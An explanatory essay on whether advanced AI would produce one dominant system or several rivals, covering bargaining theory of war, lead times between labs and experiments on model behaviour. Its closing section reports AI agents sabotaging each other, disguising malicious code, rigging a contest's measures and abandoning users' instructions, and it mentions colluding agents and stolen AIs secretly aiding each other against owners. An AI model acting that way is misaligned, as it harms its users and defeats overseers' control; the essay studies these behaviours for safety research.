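Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein admit that people could become casualties of a long war between AIs, and that a single gamble on one ruler might then be safer. In their example, the gamble has a 90% chance of going wrong, so the total risk from war would have to exceed 90% before the gamble became safer. If a world of many AIs had a 1% chance each year of a war that destroyed humanity, the total risk would reach 90% after about 230 years. At 5% a year, it would reach 90% after about 45 years.

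A world with many AIs would also give people more chances to learn. If the first AI has slightly wrong goals, developers can study its mistakes and build a better one, whereas a ruling AI with wrong goals might never allow a replacement. Companies would have less reason to cut corners in a race, because a company that came second would lose some customers but survive. But a safeguard that stops dangerous AIs from seizing power would also stop a trustworthy AI from removing the dangerous ones.

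Competition could gradually weaken the AIs that help people. Suppose two AIs start with equal resources. One reinvests everything and grows by 20% a year, while the other spends some of its income on people and grows by 18%. The generous AI's share of their combined resources falls from half to 30% after 50 years, and to 16% after a century. The AIs could prevent this by agreeing that all of them must contribute, but the selfish ones would have to accept the deal.

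Dangerous AIs might also make deals with each other instead of keeping each other in check. Eric Drexler, a researcher on emerging technologies, thinks people can prevent this. He argues in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* that collusion becomes harder as the systems become more numerous and differ more in what they know and do, especially if some are assigned to audit or attack the others' work. He mainly discusses AIs that answer people's questions. People can choose which of these to consult and what each one sees, but they would have much less control over AIs that already ran armies and could contact each other in secret, as in *AI 2027*.

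### A deal between governments

People could try to make their own agreement before AIs can bargain without them. Kokotajlo's team has since proposed one in a new scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*. According to *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the United States and China agree to ban runaway intelligence explosions and to verify that neither is cheating, which delays superintelligence until 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that several companies in several countries would keep improving their AIs slowly. The plan would therefore preserve a balance of power while people could still set its terms.

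*AI 2027* shows why such a deal might fail. In the better ending, the two governments discuss a pause in December 2027 but do nothing, because neither wants to be seen as giving in and neither trusts the technology for detecting cheating. Inspectors could check that known chips were switched off, but each country would probably hide some. A secret data centre with 5% of a country's previous computing power could do research about 5% as fast, which might not matter for a year or two. Over a longer pause, the advantage would go to whichever country was better at smuggling chips and finding the other's hidden ones.

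## How close together will the leading systems be?

A second AI can fight or bargain with the first only if it becomes powerful before the first can stop it. Even if two companies both build AGI in 2028, one system could still end up dominant. The outcome depends on how far behind the rival is, how quickly it can protect itself, and how long the leader needs to disable it.

### Attack time, defence time and lag

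Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model this comparison. The first AI needs time to prepare an attack that would permanently disable the second. The second needs time to prepare a defence that would stop any attack, but it starts later because its developers are behind. The first AI is the only winner if its attack takes less time to prepare than the second AI's lag plus its defence time.

Suppose an attack takes 30 days to prepare, a defence takes 3 days, and the second AI is 15 days behind. Its defence is ready on day 18, so both AIs survive. If each figure is uncertain by a few days, the chance of a single winner is about 0.3%. If the second AI were 60 days behind, it would have no defence when the attack came.

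The formula favours the leader, because a defender that works as fast as the attacker still loses if it starts late. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also make a provisional case that an attack will probably take less time than either the lag or the defence. To break into a computer system, an attacker needs to find only one hole that the defender has missed. If each side has the resources to find one hole, they will probably find different ones. The balance may shift towards the defender once it has the resources to find nearly all the holes. In one of their examples, the lag is probably months while attacks and defences take days, and the chance of a single winner is at least 92%.

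AI systems can already build attacks on ordinary software before defences are in place. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a controlled test in which GLM 5.3, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run), built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. The model derived these attacks from security patches that had not yet reached users.

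The 92% figure assumes that the first AI always attacks. In a later version of the model, the AI weighs the possible outcomes. If it values victory at 100, peace with its rival at 60, and a failed attack that brings retaliation at 20, it should attack only if its chance of success is above 50%. If a failed attack left it no worse off than peace, any chance of success would be enough.

An AI that doesn't know whether it is ahead has another reason to hold back, since a rival might strike while that AI is still preparing. Having many rivals also discourages attack. An AI with a 90% chance of beating each of seven rivals would have only a 48% chance of beating them all, if the outcomes were independent. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein conclude that several AIs are more likely to survive when it is unclear which is leading and when there are more of them. They assume that the AIs can't strike deals,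 but expect more survivors if deals are possible and trade gives the leader a reason to keep its word.

### A month's lead at different speeds

In this model, takeoff is the period between an AI's creation and the point when it is free to act and can attack or defend itself. The length of takeoff doesn't affect the result because it delays both AIs equally.

Bostrom thought the shape of takeoff mattered. In his example, an AI takes nine months to go from human level to driving most of its own improvement, then only three more to reach strong superintelligence. A company with a six-month lead would have a superintelligence three months before its nearest rival's AI was driving most of its own improvement. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein disagree because success in their model depends only on timing, but they accept that the shape could matter if success also depends on how much stronger the attacker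 is.

Faster progress would almost certainly widen the gap in ability between leading developers. If two developers stay one month apart, the gap equals one month of ordinary progress at normal speed, two months at double speed and ten months at tenfold speed. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its capabilities index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so a one-month lead equals about 1 point at normal speed and 12 at tenfold speed. For comparison, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 were about 8 points apart.

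Under one formula that Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein mention, the leader's chance of winning can equal its share of the two sides' combined strength. If strength means effective compute, and this ordinarily grows tenfold a year, a one-month lead gives the leader a 55% chance of winning at that pace and an 87% chance if progress is ten times as fast.

Faster AIs might also prepare attacks and defences more quickly. In the next table, an attack takes 120 days to prepare at normal speed, a defence takes 30, and the second AI is always 30 days behind the leader. The days count from when the leader could first start preparing.

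| Speed of progress | Gap in ordinary progress | Attack ready | Defence ready | Survivors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1 month | Day 120 | Day 60 | Both |
| Double | 2 months | Day 60 | Day 45 | Both |
| Tenfold | 10 months | Day 12 | Day 33 | Leader only |

Suppose, with invented figures, that the leading AI's attack takes 90 days at normal speed. The second AI survives if it is less than 90 days behind, but at tenfold speed that margin shrinks to nine days. Physical work could change the result. If the attack also requires 30 days of work that the AI can't speed up, such as building drones, it takes 39 days at tenfold speed, and the second AI survives if it is less than 39 days behind.

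The calculation also assumes that each developer speeds up only when its own AI is good enough. If the follower could rent the leader's AI, both might speed up on the same day. The gap would stay at one month of ordinary progress, or about three days at tenfold speed, and both AIs would survive. A company that wants to widen its lead therefore has a reason to keep its best research AI to itself.

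How many companies stay in contention depends much more on the speed of progress after AGI than on when AGI arrives. Three companies could reach AGI within weeks of each other in 2027, then improve at only twice the previous pace and remain close competitors. One company could instead reach it in 2045 and improve so quickly that within a month its rivals could no longer catch up.

The arrival date still helps in predicting how close the leading systems will be. If AGI arrives in 2027, the present gaps between companies are a reasonable guide to the gaps then, whereas nobody knows who will be leading in 2045. Most forecasts of AGI in 2027 also assume that AI will accelerate its own development, which is still disputed. If those forecasts are right, a lead of a few months would mean a larger gap in capability than it would at today's pace of progress.

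### Stealing, copying and buying

A follower could catch up by stealing the leader's weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned. If it took ten days to copy the weights and start using them, the thief would be ten days behind. In ten days, the leader would make a third of a month's progress at normal speed, but more than three months' worth at tenfold speed. In the last row of the table, the thief's defence would be ready on day 13, one day too late. A thief who could steal only once might soon fall further behind.

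Stealing the training recipe helps less than stealing the weights, because the thief still has to train the model. If training took three months, a leader moving at ten times the normal speed would make 30 months of normal progress in that time. Lifland and colleagues think that if a company trains a superhuman AI researcher in the near future, China will probably be able to steal the recipe and maybe even the weights.

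An AI stolen by another country would not necessarily become a rival to the original. If the AI secretly had goals of its own, both copies might share those goals and help each other against their owners.

The thief would also need hardware. According to Bogaart and colleagues, about 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. A country with a seventh of the hardware could run about a seventh as many experiments and copies of a stolen AI system that does research. Under the formula Cotra uses for Anthropic, it would find better methods a seventh as fast. China could narrow the gap by buying more chips, including illegally. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, mentions trade data suggesting that smugglers moved $3 billion of chips to China through Malaysia, but that is far too little to close a sevenfold gap.

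A follower can learn from a stronger model without breaking into its developer's systems, by training its own model on the stronger model's outputs. This is called distillation. It works only with models the follower can use, so the follower can get close to the leader's public models while a more capable private model stays out of reach. Companies with little hardware have good reason to try distillation. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes that in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu AI, combined.

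### OpenAI, Anthropic and Google

The three leading American companies are very close together, at least in the models they have shown to outsiders. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra topped Epoch's index with a score of 166, two points ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, according to Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. That lead is worth less than two months of ordinary progress. OpenAI was ahead in mathematics and Anthropic in software engineering.

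By 23 October, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 shared first place with GPT-6 Astra. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had tied with Fable 5.1. Mantell and Stewart (2026) write in *The Epoch Brief* that this result was the closest Gemini had been to the frontier since February. Five days later, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, which only selected users could try, came first on a different ranking (Artificial Analysis, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, 2026). On a test of office-style work, however, models from several other companies beat it, including the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro.

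On 18 November, Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) ranked Google third again, with Neon, its fourth model in seven weeks, behind GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. First place had changed hands within three weeks, which suggests that several companies could reach AGI at nearly the same time.

Google's recovery shows that a company that has fallen well behind can still catch up. This makes it stronger evidence for several winners than a close race between companies that had always been level would be. Tadepalli recalls the research firm SemiAnalysis arguing that Google DeepMind was no longer a frontier laboratory, citing departures from its reinforcement learning teams and poor use of its computing power.

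Anthropic has reportedly sped up. If it had progressed at about twice its usual pace since October 2025 while its rivals stayed at that usual pace, it would have gained roughly a year of ordinary progress on them. The public rankings show no such lead. Its rivals may have sped up too, Anthropic may have started from behind, or its advantage may be in models that nobody outside the company can use.

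A single release can still open a sizeable gap. Bogaart and colleagues report that Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on Epoch's index in November, eight points above Argon's October score. Eight points is about seven months of ordinary progress. Google has since released better models, so that gap overstates how far behind it is now, but even a brief lead of that size could be enough to win at a critical moment.

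### Chinese and open-weight models

Chinese developers are further behind. Epoch AI finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, and that Chinese models have trailed by four to 14 months, with an average of seven. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation estimated that DeepSeek V4 was about eight months behind in the spring of 2026.

More recent comparisons show a smaller gap. Moonshot, a Chinese company, published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November. According to *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), it matched a score Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. The lag grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model, so by 3 December Kimi was 93 days behind. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was then 177 days behind, so the gap between open and closed models is not just a gap between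 China and the United States.

A lag of the same length leaves followers further behind in ability when progress is faster, as in the one-month example. In the spring, Epoch AI estimated that open models had trailed closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points, since January. At the usual pace of 14 points a year, a four-month lag would be less than 5 points. The gap was larger because the leading models had been improving unusually fast.

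Systems with similar general scores may also differ widely in the skills that matter most in a conflict. In July, when Kimi K3 came out, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and CAISI tested its hacking ability. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) includes 41 tasks in which a model tries to exploit flaws in the software that runs code in the Chrome browser. The best models gained full control in 20 of them on average, while Kimi K3 did so in none. Yet by Raschka's general measure, Kimi K3 was only 95 days behind when its weights came out.

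The next version did much better. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that K3.1 Pro matched Anthropic's model from June on three new simulated networks. In July, AISI estimated the gap in hacking at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025, and it thinks the gap has broadly held since then. A lag of that length could be fatal if the leading system could disable a rival within weeks, though it would hardly matter if doing so took years.

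It is unclear whether followers are catching up. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open models are 4.4 months behind closed ones in the length of task they can complete, but that this length doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. At those rates, open models would catch up in about 11 months. However, Mozilla campaigns for open AI, and followers that learn from a leader's outputs will probably slow down as they approach it. Ahmed's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) suggests that export controls and a crackdown on distillation could leave Chinese models up to nine months behind.

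Chinese models are much closer to the frontier than one would expect from China's hardware alone. Bogaart and colleagues report that the computing capacity added each quarter doubles every nine months. If China's quarterly additions were a seventh of America's and grew at the same rate, China would be about 26 months behind in hardware. Its models trail by only three to eight months, so efficient methods and learning from rivals must make up much of the difference.

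Catching up with the leaders may become harder if AI takes over research. A company with little hardware can now use methods that others have discovered, but automated researchers would have to run on the company's scarce hardware. American companies could also keep their best models private, which would prevent rivals from distilling them. Both changes would favour American companies over Chinese ones, but not necessarily one American company over the others.

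### Leads that outsiders can't see

All these comparisons start when a model becomes available. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If the leader uses a model in house for three months before releasing it and the follower releases its model at once, a public gap of two months means a real gap of five. The public gap is inaccurate only when one company waits longer than the other to release its model.

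METR saw unreleased models at Anthropic, but nobody has published a comparison of unreleased models across companies. The evidence of late 2026 could therefore still be consistent with a single winner, mainly if one company has a large hidden lead. Such a lead would be most dangerous if the company used its private model to speed up research while its rivals had only its public one. The companies' products could then seem equally capable for months while the real gap grew.

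Hidden systems could also make the leading AI more cautious. In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model, an AI is less likely to attack if it can't tell whether a rival has a better system. An AI could remove that doubt by breaking into its rivals' computers, and it would have more reason to attack if it found that it was well ahead.

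## Why capable agents might fight although both would lose by it

If several AI systems are so evenly matched that none can quickly disable the others, a war between them would destroy resources they could have shared. Very capable systems should notice this, but human leaders usually notice it too and still start wars. Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) asks how this could happen even if every leader were perfectly rational. His answer applies to AIs better than many theories of war do, because it doesn't rely on anger, pride or stupidity.

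Fearon criticises the common explanation that states fight because no world government stops them. The lack of a government makes war possible, but it doesn't explain why two states would choose war over a settlement that would leave both better off. The simplest argument that rival AIs will fight, which starts from incompatible goals and unequal growth, also doesn't explain why they wouldn't settle.

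### The deals that both sides prefer to war

Suppose A and B are in dispute over resources worth 100. A would win a war with probability 0.6, the winner would take everything, and each side would lose 10 from the fighting itself. A can expect 50 from a war (60 minus 10) and B can expect 30 (40 minus 10). A therefore prefers any peaceful split that gives it more than 50, and B prefers any that gives A less than 70, so both would do better with a split between those figures than with a war.

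The range of acceptable deals is 20 wide, the sum of the harm war would do to A and to B. More destructive weapons widen this range, so a war that would ruin both AIs should be easier to avoid than a less destructive one. But the weaker side may still do badly from a deal. If A had a 95% chance of winning, B would do better to hand over everything than to fight.

Fearon assumes that there is one true probability that A would win, that the two sides can divide the stakes in any proportion, and that neither side likes gambling. He thinks few leaders have broken the last assumption, with Hitler as a possible exception. An AI might break it more easily. If A needs at least 80 units for the only project it cares about, a guaranteed 65 is worthless to it, and it would rather take a 60% chance of winning everything.

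### Hidden strength

Now suppose B wrongly believes that A's chance of winning is only 0.3. B expects 60 from a war, so it will offer A at most 40. A still wants more than 50, so they fight.

If B is rational, it should wonder why A refuses. A may know something that B doesn't, and if they shared their information, they could agree on the odds and find a deal. Fearon argues that they often don't share it because each gains by bluffing. B can't learn anything from A's claim to be strong, because A would say the same if it were weak. If A is strong, it may have to reveal its plans to prove it.

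Before the Russo-Japanese War began in 1904, Russian leaders thought they would almost certainly win, while the Japanese chief of staff gave Japan an even chance if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence and knew how much its army had improved. But the Russians had no reason to believe Japanese boasts, and Japan would have spoiled its attack by revealing the plan.

Two sides can also fight when they agree exactly about their strength. Suppose both know that A would win with probability 0.6, but only B knows whether a war would cost it 10 or 35, which are equally likely. If A demands 70, B will give in either way. If A demands 95, B will give in if its cost is 35 and fight if it is 10. A then gets 95 if B gives in and an expected 50 if they fight, for an average of 72.5. So A does better by demanding 95, despite the 50% risk of war.

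AIs may be able to solve this problem in a way that people can't. Clifton, of the Center on Long-Term Risk, which works on preventing conflict between AIs, suggests that each AI could copy itself and let the copies inspect each other. The copies would report back only what the two sides need for a bargain. For example, they might report that one side has a 60% chance of winning without revealing the secret weapon behind that figure.

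Once such proof is possible, most AIs may have to provide it. The strongest AIs gain by proving their strength, because weaker rivals will then give in. Rivals can then infer that any AI that offers no proof is weaker than those, so the strongest of the remaining AIs gain by proving their strength too, and so on. But this reasoning fails if an AI can't prove its strength without exposing a weakness.

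Hacking is likely to matter in a war between AIs, and it gives each side an especially strong reason not to disclose what it can do. A tank still works after the enemy has seen it, but if an AI reveals a flaw it has found in its rival's software, the rival will fix the flaw and the AI can no longer exploit it. Inspection by copies could avoid this, but only if the copies can't smuggle the secret out.

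Each AI would also have to show that the copy is accurate and that the original actually controls its weapons. Even an accurate copy may be hard to understand. Clifton points out that the only way to learn how willing a very complex system is to fight may be to simulate its behavior, which could take a lot of computing power. Advanced AI could greatly reduce the problem of hidden strength, but probably not while AIs are as hard to interpret as they are now.

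### Promises that the stronger side would break

Complete openness would not prevent every war. Suppose everyone knows that A's chance of winning will soon rise from 0.6 to 0.9. A will then expect 80 from a war, so B can hope for at most 20 in any later deal. Fighting now is worth 30 to B, so B attacks.

A would promise B 35 forever, because A would keep 65 instead of the 50 it can expect from a war now. But once A is stronger, it will do better by breaking the promise, and B knows this. Fearon stresses that B fears the peace it will have to accept later, not necessarily an attack. Letting B inspect A might even make things worse, by proving that A is about to become stronger.

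In this example, B prefers war to even the best later deal once A's future chance of winning exceeds 0.8. That is 20 percentage points above A's present chance, and the two sides' combined losses from war are also 20. Shifts of that size between states usually take years. In 1914 German leaders worried about Russian military reforms that would not be complete until 1917. AI could shift power much faster. In the earlier example of two developers a month apart, a tenfold speed-up in progress raised the leader's chance of winning by 32 percentage points.

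An advantage for whoever attacks first causes a similar problem. Fearon compares it to two gunslingers who would each most like to shoot the other in the back but prefer peace to a gunfight. People who deal with each other repeatedly can often keep the peace by punishing whoever cheats, but this doesn't work if the first attack kills the other gunslinger or permanently disables the rival AI, because the victim can't retaliate.

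Suppose attacking first adds 15 percentage points to the attacker's chance of winning. A can now expect 65 from a surprise attack, and B can expect 45. These add up to 110, but there is only 100 to share, so no split can give both sides as much as they expect from attacking first. Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages have often been large enough to cause a war by themselves. He thinks they more often narrow the range of possible deals, which makes bluffing and other problems more dangerous.

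AIs might overcome some of these problems by showing each other their source code. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) describes programs that play a game once, in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do worse if both betray than if both cooperate. The programs can read each other's code and reason about what it will do. Some of them cooperate with each other even when their code differs, and never cooperate with a program that betrays them. However, these are idealised programs whose behaviour follows from formal proofs, and nobody can yet prove much about what a large neural network will do.

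A rising AI could also give away some of its new strength. If A handed B enough chips to hold A's future chance of winning to 0.75, B could get up to 35 in a later deal and might have no reason to attack. Fearon notes that European powers that gained territory sometimes similarly let their rivals gain some too. B would still have to check that A had not found a better algorithm, which is much harder than counting chips.

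Building a joint successor would be a more complete solution, but it takes time. Clifton warns that an AI may fall dangerously far behind while redesigning itself to be more trustworthy. Rapid growth would therefore make binding promises more necessary, but also make it riskier to stop and develop them.

If B could instead commit to fighting later unless it kept its present share, A would have less to gain from growing stronger, and B would have no need to attack now. This would work only if A believed the commitment and had not already committed to demanding more.

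### Prizes that won't divide

Some prizes, such as a throne or a holy site, are hard to split. Fearon finds this the least convincing reason for war, because the side that gives up the prize can receive money or something else in return. The two sides can also take turns or draw lots. Mafia bosses have used lotteries to share out construction contracts among families without fighting.

Powell (2006) argues that wars over indivisible prizes are caused by commitment problems. Suppose A and B can draw lots for a prize worth 100, with a 60% chance for A. A expects 60 from the draw and B expects 40. Both prefer this to war, from which A expects 50 and B expects less than 40. But if A loses the draw, it gets nothing by accepting the result and can still expect 50 by fighting. The lottery therefore works only if A can commit in advance to accepting a loss.

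Two AIs that want the same scientific data or engineering design can both have it, because it can be copied. But only one system can have the power to overrule everyone else, and copying a weapon might destroy the balance of power between the two AIs. Advanced AI would probably leave fewer things worth fighting over but make sole control more valuable.

### From wars with humanity to wars between AIs

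In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein applies Fearon's model to a conflict between people and AIs of roughly human-level power. He argues that hidden strength and broken promises would be especially serious problems. Scores on AI benchmarks don't translate into a chance of winning a war, and there would be no earlier AI wars to learn from. AIs and people may also draw different conclusions from the same evidence. Some people may assume that AIs will always obey, and so put humanity's chance of victory at 100%.

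Some of these problems would be smaller between two AIs. They would take each other seriously as opponents, and similar training might lead them to interpret evidence in similar ways. But if they shared a tendency to overrate themselves, as two copies of an overconfident model would, each could still expect to win. They would also have no record of earlier wars between AIs to learn from.

Goldstein expects power to shift towards AIs as developers use more data and computing power, and as AIs improve themselves. Between AIs, only the difference in growth matters. If both double their strength, neither has a new reason to attack. The danger comes when one AI suddenly gains an important ability, such as much better hacking, before the other does. Goldstein cites later work by Fearon suggesting that rational rivals can often handle gradual shifts through bargaining. The rising side can make a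 series of small concessions as power shifts, but a sudden shift may leave no time for this.

Goldstein also worries that a war between people and AIs would have no natural limits. Human armies often stop at a river or border, or avoid attacking civilians, because each side expects the other to do the same. AIs may have no civilians or cities to protect. In his example, each side gets 0.4 if both fight a limited war and 0.1 if both fight a total war. If only one shows restraint, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. So each side should show restraint only if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do so.

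Two AIs would have more in common with each other than either would with people. Both would need chips and electricity, so they might agree not to attack power stations. But such limits might not protect people. Neither AI would have to fear biological weapons for its own sake, because they can't infect computers. Data centres may also be in cities, where attacks on them could kill people nearby.

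Goldstein suggests measuring AI capabilities more carefully and limiting how fast they grow, which should also make wars between AIs less likely. He also suggests building AIs that think in very different ways, so that they find it hard to join forces against people. This could make wars between them more likely, because such AIs might find it harder to agree with each other.

### Why intelligence doesn't guarantee peace

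The Center on Long-Term Risk's *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?* introduces a 2022 series of posts on conflict between AGIs and considers two reasons why AIs might not avoid it. They may be able to start a harmful war before they can prevent one, or the war may not be harmful by their own standards.

Clifton adds a cause that Fearon left out. Fearon assumed that the two sides would reach a stable peace if one were possible. Clifton assumes only that each side does what seems best given its beliefs about the other, and those beliefs may be wrong. In the game of Chicken, two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses face. If each is confident enough that the other will swerve, both will reasonably drive straight on and crash.

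The ability to make binding commitments can make this worse. With the numbers from the first example, A might commit to accept no less than 65 because it expects B to give in, while B might commit to give A no more than 55 because it expects A to give in. Both sides would prefer either deal to war, but the two commitments are incompatible and neither side can back down.

Kokotajlo (2019) warns in *The "Commitment Races" problem* that disaster can follow when AIs that care only about consequences make commitments too soon. An AI that commits first may force its rival to adapt, so each has a reason to hurry. Each may even have a reason to avoid learning of its rival's commitment, since knowing about it would give it a reason to yield. Inspecting each other solves this only if both AIs do it before they commit.

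A waiting period could help. If no commitment took effect for a day, both AIs would have time to notice that their demands clashed. But each might then wait for the other to revise its demand. Clifton suggests a series of fallback procedures, in which AIs whose demands clash bargain again, though the same problem could arise in the new round.

He also warns that a small improvement in the ability to make believable promises could do more harm than good. Perfectly believable promises might prevent many wars, but slightly more believable ones might mainly encourage AIs to make threats, since an AI has little reason to make threats it knows will be ignored.

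### AIs that want to fight

In the cases so far, both sides have preferred some deal to war, but an AI that values harm to its rival might not. Clifton describes two extreme cases: a purely spiteful AI, which wants only to make its rival worse off, and an unforgiving AI, which would rather punish its rival forever than accept anything but its preferred settlement. He considers both unlikely, but milder versions could make war more likely.

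Suppose B counts each unit A receives as a loss of half a unit to itself. B would then let A have at most about 63 of the 100 units, instead of 70. If both AIs cared as much about harming each other as about helping themselves, no deal would leave both better off than war.

Developers could make an AI spiteful by accident. If a company trains two AIs side by side and keeps the one with the higher score, an AI can improve its chances of being kept by lowering the other's score. It might learn to give up one point to reduce its rival's score by two. Clifton suggests finding and removing this kind of competition from training, so long as this doesn't make the AIs less useful. The Center on Long-Term Risk thinks such changes could make spite less likely even if developers failed to give an AI the goals they intended and didn't know exactly what its goals were.

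### Obedient AIs in wars their owners don't want

An AI that tries to do what its owners want should ask before it starts a war. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *When is intent alignment sufficient or necessary to reduce AGI conflict?* (2022) argues that this isn't enough to prevent conflicts that the owners would reject if they thought carefully about how those conflicts came about. Better AI design can't solve the separate problem of a ruler who knowingly orders an unjustified war.

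An obedient AI might be bad at bargaining or misunderstand what its owners would give up for peace. Owners in a hurry could build their defences around AIs that can't prove their intentions to others, and later be unable to replace those AIs. AIs could also unintentionally distort their owners' wishes. For example, a government that gets all its advice from an AI might slowly come to see a reasonable offer as an insult. If a disaster left the owners unable to correct the AI, it could act on a mistaken idea of what they wanted.

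Asking the owner for permission may also come too late to prevent a war. An owner might approve a policy of never giving in to threats because it sounds sensible and has no immediate drawback. If the AI makes that policy binding, the decision that causes a war could come months before the first attack, without anyone recognising that it was about war.

One objection is that obedient AIs could solve these problems for us, because they would soon study negotiation better than people do. The Center on Long-Term Risk accepts that much of the research could wait for them. But a solution may be useless if the first powerful AIs have already made harmful commitments. The Center therefore wants people to prepare guidance for the owners of early AIs on which commitments those AIs should avoid.

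### Different ideas of a fair deal

Two AIs can both want a fair agreement and still fail to reach one. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which two players must choose the same option to get anything.

| | First player gets | Second player gets |
|---|---|---|
| Both choose option one | 4 | 1 |
| Both choose option two | 2 | 2 |
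| They choose differently | 0 | 0 |

A player who wants the largest combined gain will choose option one, while a player who wants to do the most for whoever is worse off will choose option two. Another reasonable rule, maximising the product of the two players' gains, favours tossing a coin between the options. All three rules treat the players impartially, but if the players follow different ones, both may get nothing, even if they know everything about each other's payoffs.

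Stastny and colleagues trained small AI agents separately and then paired them. In games with one obvious way to cooperate, the agents usually cooperated. In games like the one above, they did slightly worse with partners trained on the same idea of fairness, and much worse with partners trained on a different one. In a game about collecting coins, some agents mistook their partner's attempt to be fair for cheating and punished it.

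The team then gave agents a list of acceptable rules. When an agent saw that its partner was following another rule on the list, it could switch to that rule instead of punishing the partner. Cooperation improved greatly, and failed only when the partners' lists had no rule in common. But flexible agents were easy to exploit. If one agent accepts two rules and its partner accepts only one of them, they will end up following the partner's rule. Each side therefore gains by accepting only the rule it prefers, as long as the other side is flexible.

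### Ways to make failure less costly

*Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, a post by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, proposes as a compromise that an agent should sometimes accept a deal it considers unfair, but only if the other side gets less than it would have from the deal the agent considers fair.

In the first example, suppose B thinks A should get 60, but A insists on 65. Always giving in would give A a reason to keep demanding more, while always refusing would lead to a fight that leaves B with 30 instead of 35. B can instead accept the demand slightly less than two thirds of the time. A then gets just under 60 on average, so it gains nothing by exaggerating what it thinks is fair. B averages about 33, which is better than the 30 it would get by always fighting. But if A sincerely believes that 65 is fair and won't move, they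 still fight more than a third of the time.

Agents could also make a clash less harmful without deciding who should give way. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) studies agreements that leave no player worse off, however the players would otherwise have behaved. In one version of Chicken, the players agree to write down their moves instead of making them, then accept a milder outcome.

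| What they write | Result without the agreement | Result with it |
|---|---|---|
| Both refuse to swerve | −9 each | −2 each |
| One refuses, the other swerves | 5 and 1 | 5 and 3 |
| Both swerve | 3 each | 4 each |

Each new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5, so the players have the same reasons to refuse or swerve as before and should expect each other to make the same choices. They can sign the agreement even if each is sure that the other would have swerved. To produce the milder results, they use payments and a move neither would normally choose, in which the second player gives up completely. If both write that they refuse, a lottery decides whether they really crash, with a 5 in 12 chance, or both swerve.

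Sauerberg and Oesterheld tested several kinds of agreement on 50,000 random games of each of seven sizes. These agreements were possible much more often when players could pay each other. But payments also gave players more to argue about, because many agreements may help both sides, and each side will prefer a different one. Players who avoid fighting over who should yield can still end up fighting over which agreement to sign.

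*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) examines programs that read each other's code and renegotiate when their demands clash. Under fairly mild assumptions about what the players believe, each can secure at least the lowest payoff it would get from any efficient outcome. An outcome is efficient if no change could make one player better off without hurting the other. In ordinary Chicken with the payoffs above, this minimum is 1 instead of −9. Renegotiation can't guarantee more than this minimum, so the players could still lose much of the possible gains.

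Developers could also give an AI an extra goal that others could threaten without harming anyone. In Clifton's example, an AI responds to a threat to simulate clouds just as it would to a threat against something its owners value. An enemy could then demand as much by threatening to simulate clouds, and nobody would suffer if bargaining failed. But the enemy would have to believe that the AI would make concessions to prevent the simulation. If it suspected a trick, it would go back to threatening people.

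## How today's AI models behave towards rivals

Bargaining theory explains why capable agents might fight, and experiments with today's models provide some evidence of how often they would. Models that play the leaders of rival states usually escalate, and agents with clashing instructions sabotage each other. But the newest models often make peace without help, and agents that should be competing sometimes fix prices instead. In the best-known real incidents, AI agents worked together when they weren't supposed to.

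### Three agents with clashing instructions

The most relevant test appears in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026). Three copies of one Claude model shared a machine, and each had to translate the same Python program into a different language, such as Rust or TypeScript. At first, none knew that the others existed. They had four hours and enough control over the machine to lock each other out. Anthropic ran the test 120 times with each of several models.

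Every model soon assumed that the others were obstructing it on purpose. The agents disabled each other's accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly shut down competing programs, and disguised malicious code as another agent's work. With the older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most runs either ended with one agent forcing the others out or never settled. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce.

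That figure covers only how the runs ended, and Mythos models often locked the others out before making peace. Anthropic warns that more capable models don't necessarily coordinate better and can use force more quickly.

In several runs, Mythos 5 agents settled the matter with a contest to see which language performed best. The Rust agent looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour Rust. The losers then gave up, abandoning their users' instructions, although they could have kept fighting. In Powell's account of lotteries, a loser who can still fight has no reason to accept the result. These agents accepted it anyway, perhaps because their training makes them cooperative or because little was at stake.

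The main weakness is that Anthropic tested only copies of its own models. Copies reason alike, which may help them understand each other, so agents from different companies might find it harder to reach a truce. Still, these copies fought because they had different tasks, so copies of one model don't always act as a single power.

### Simulated nuclear crises

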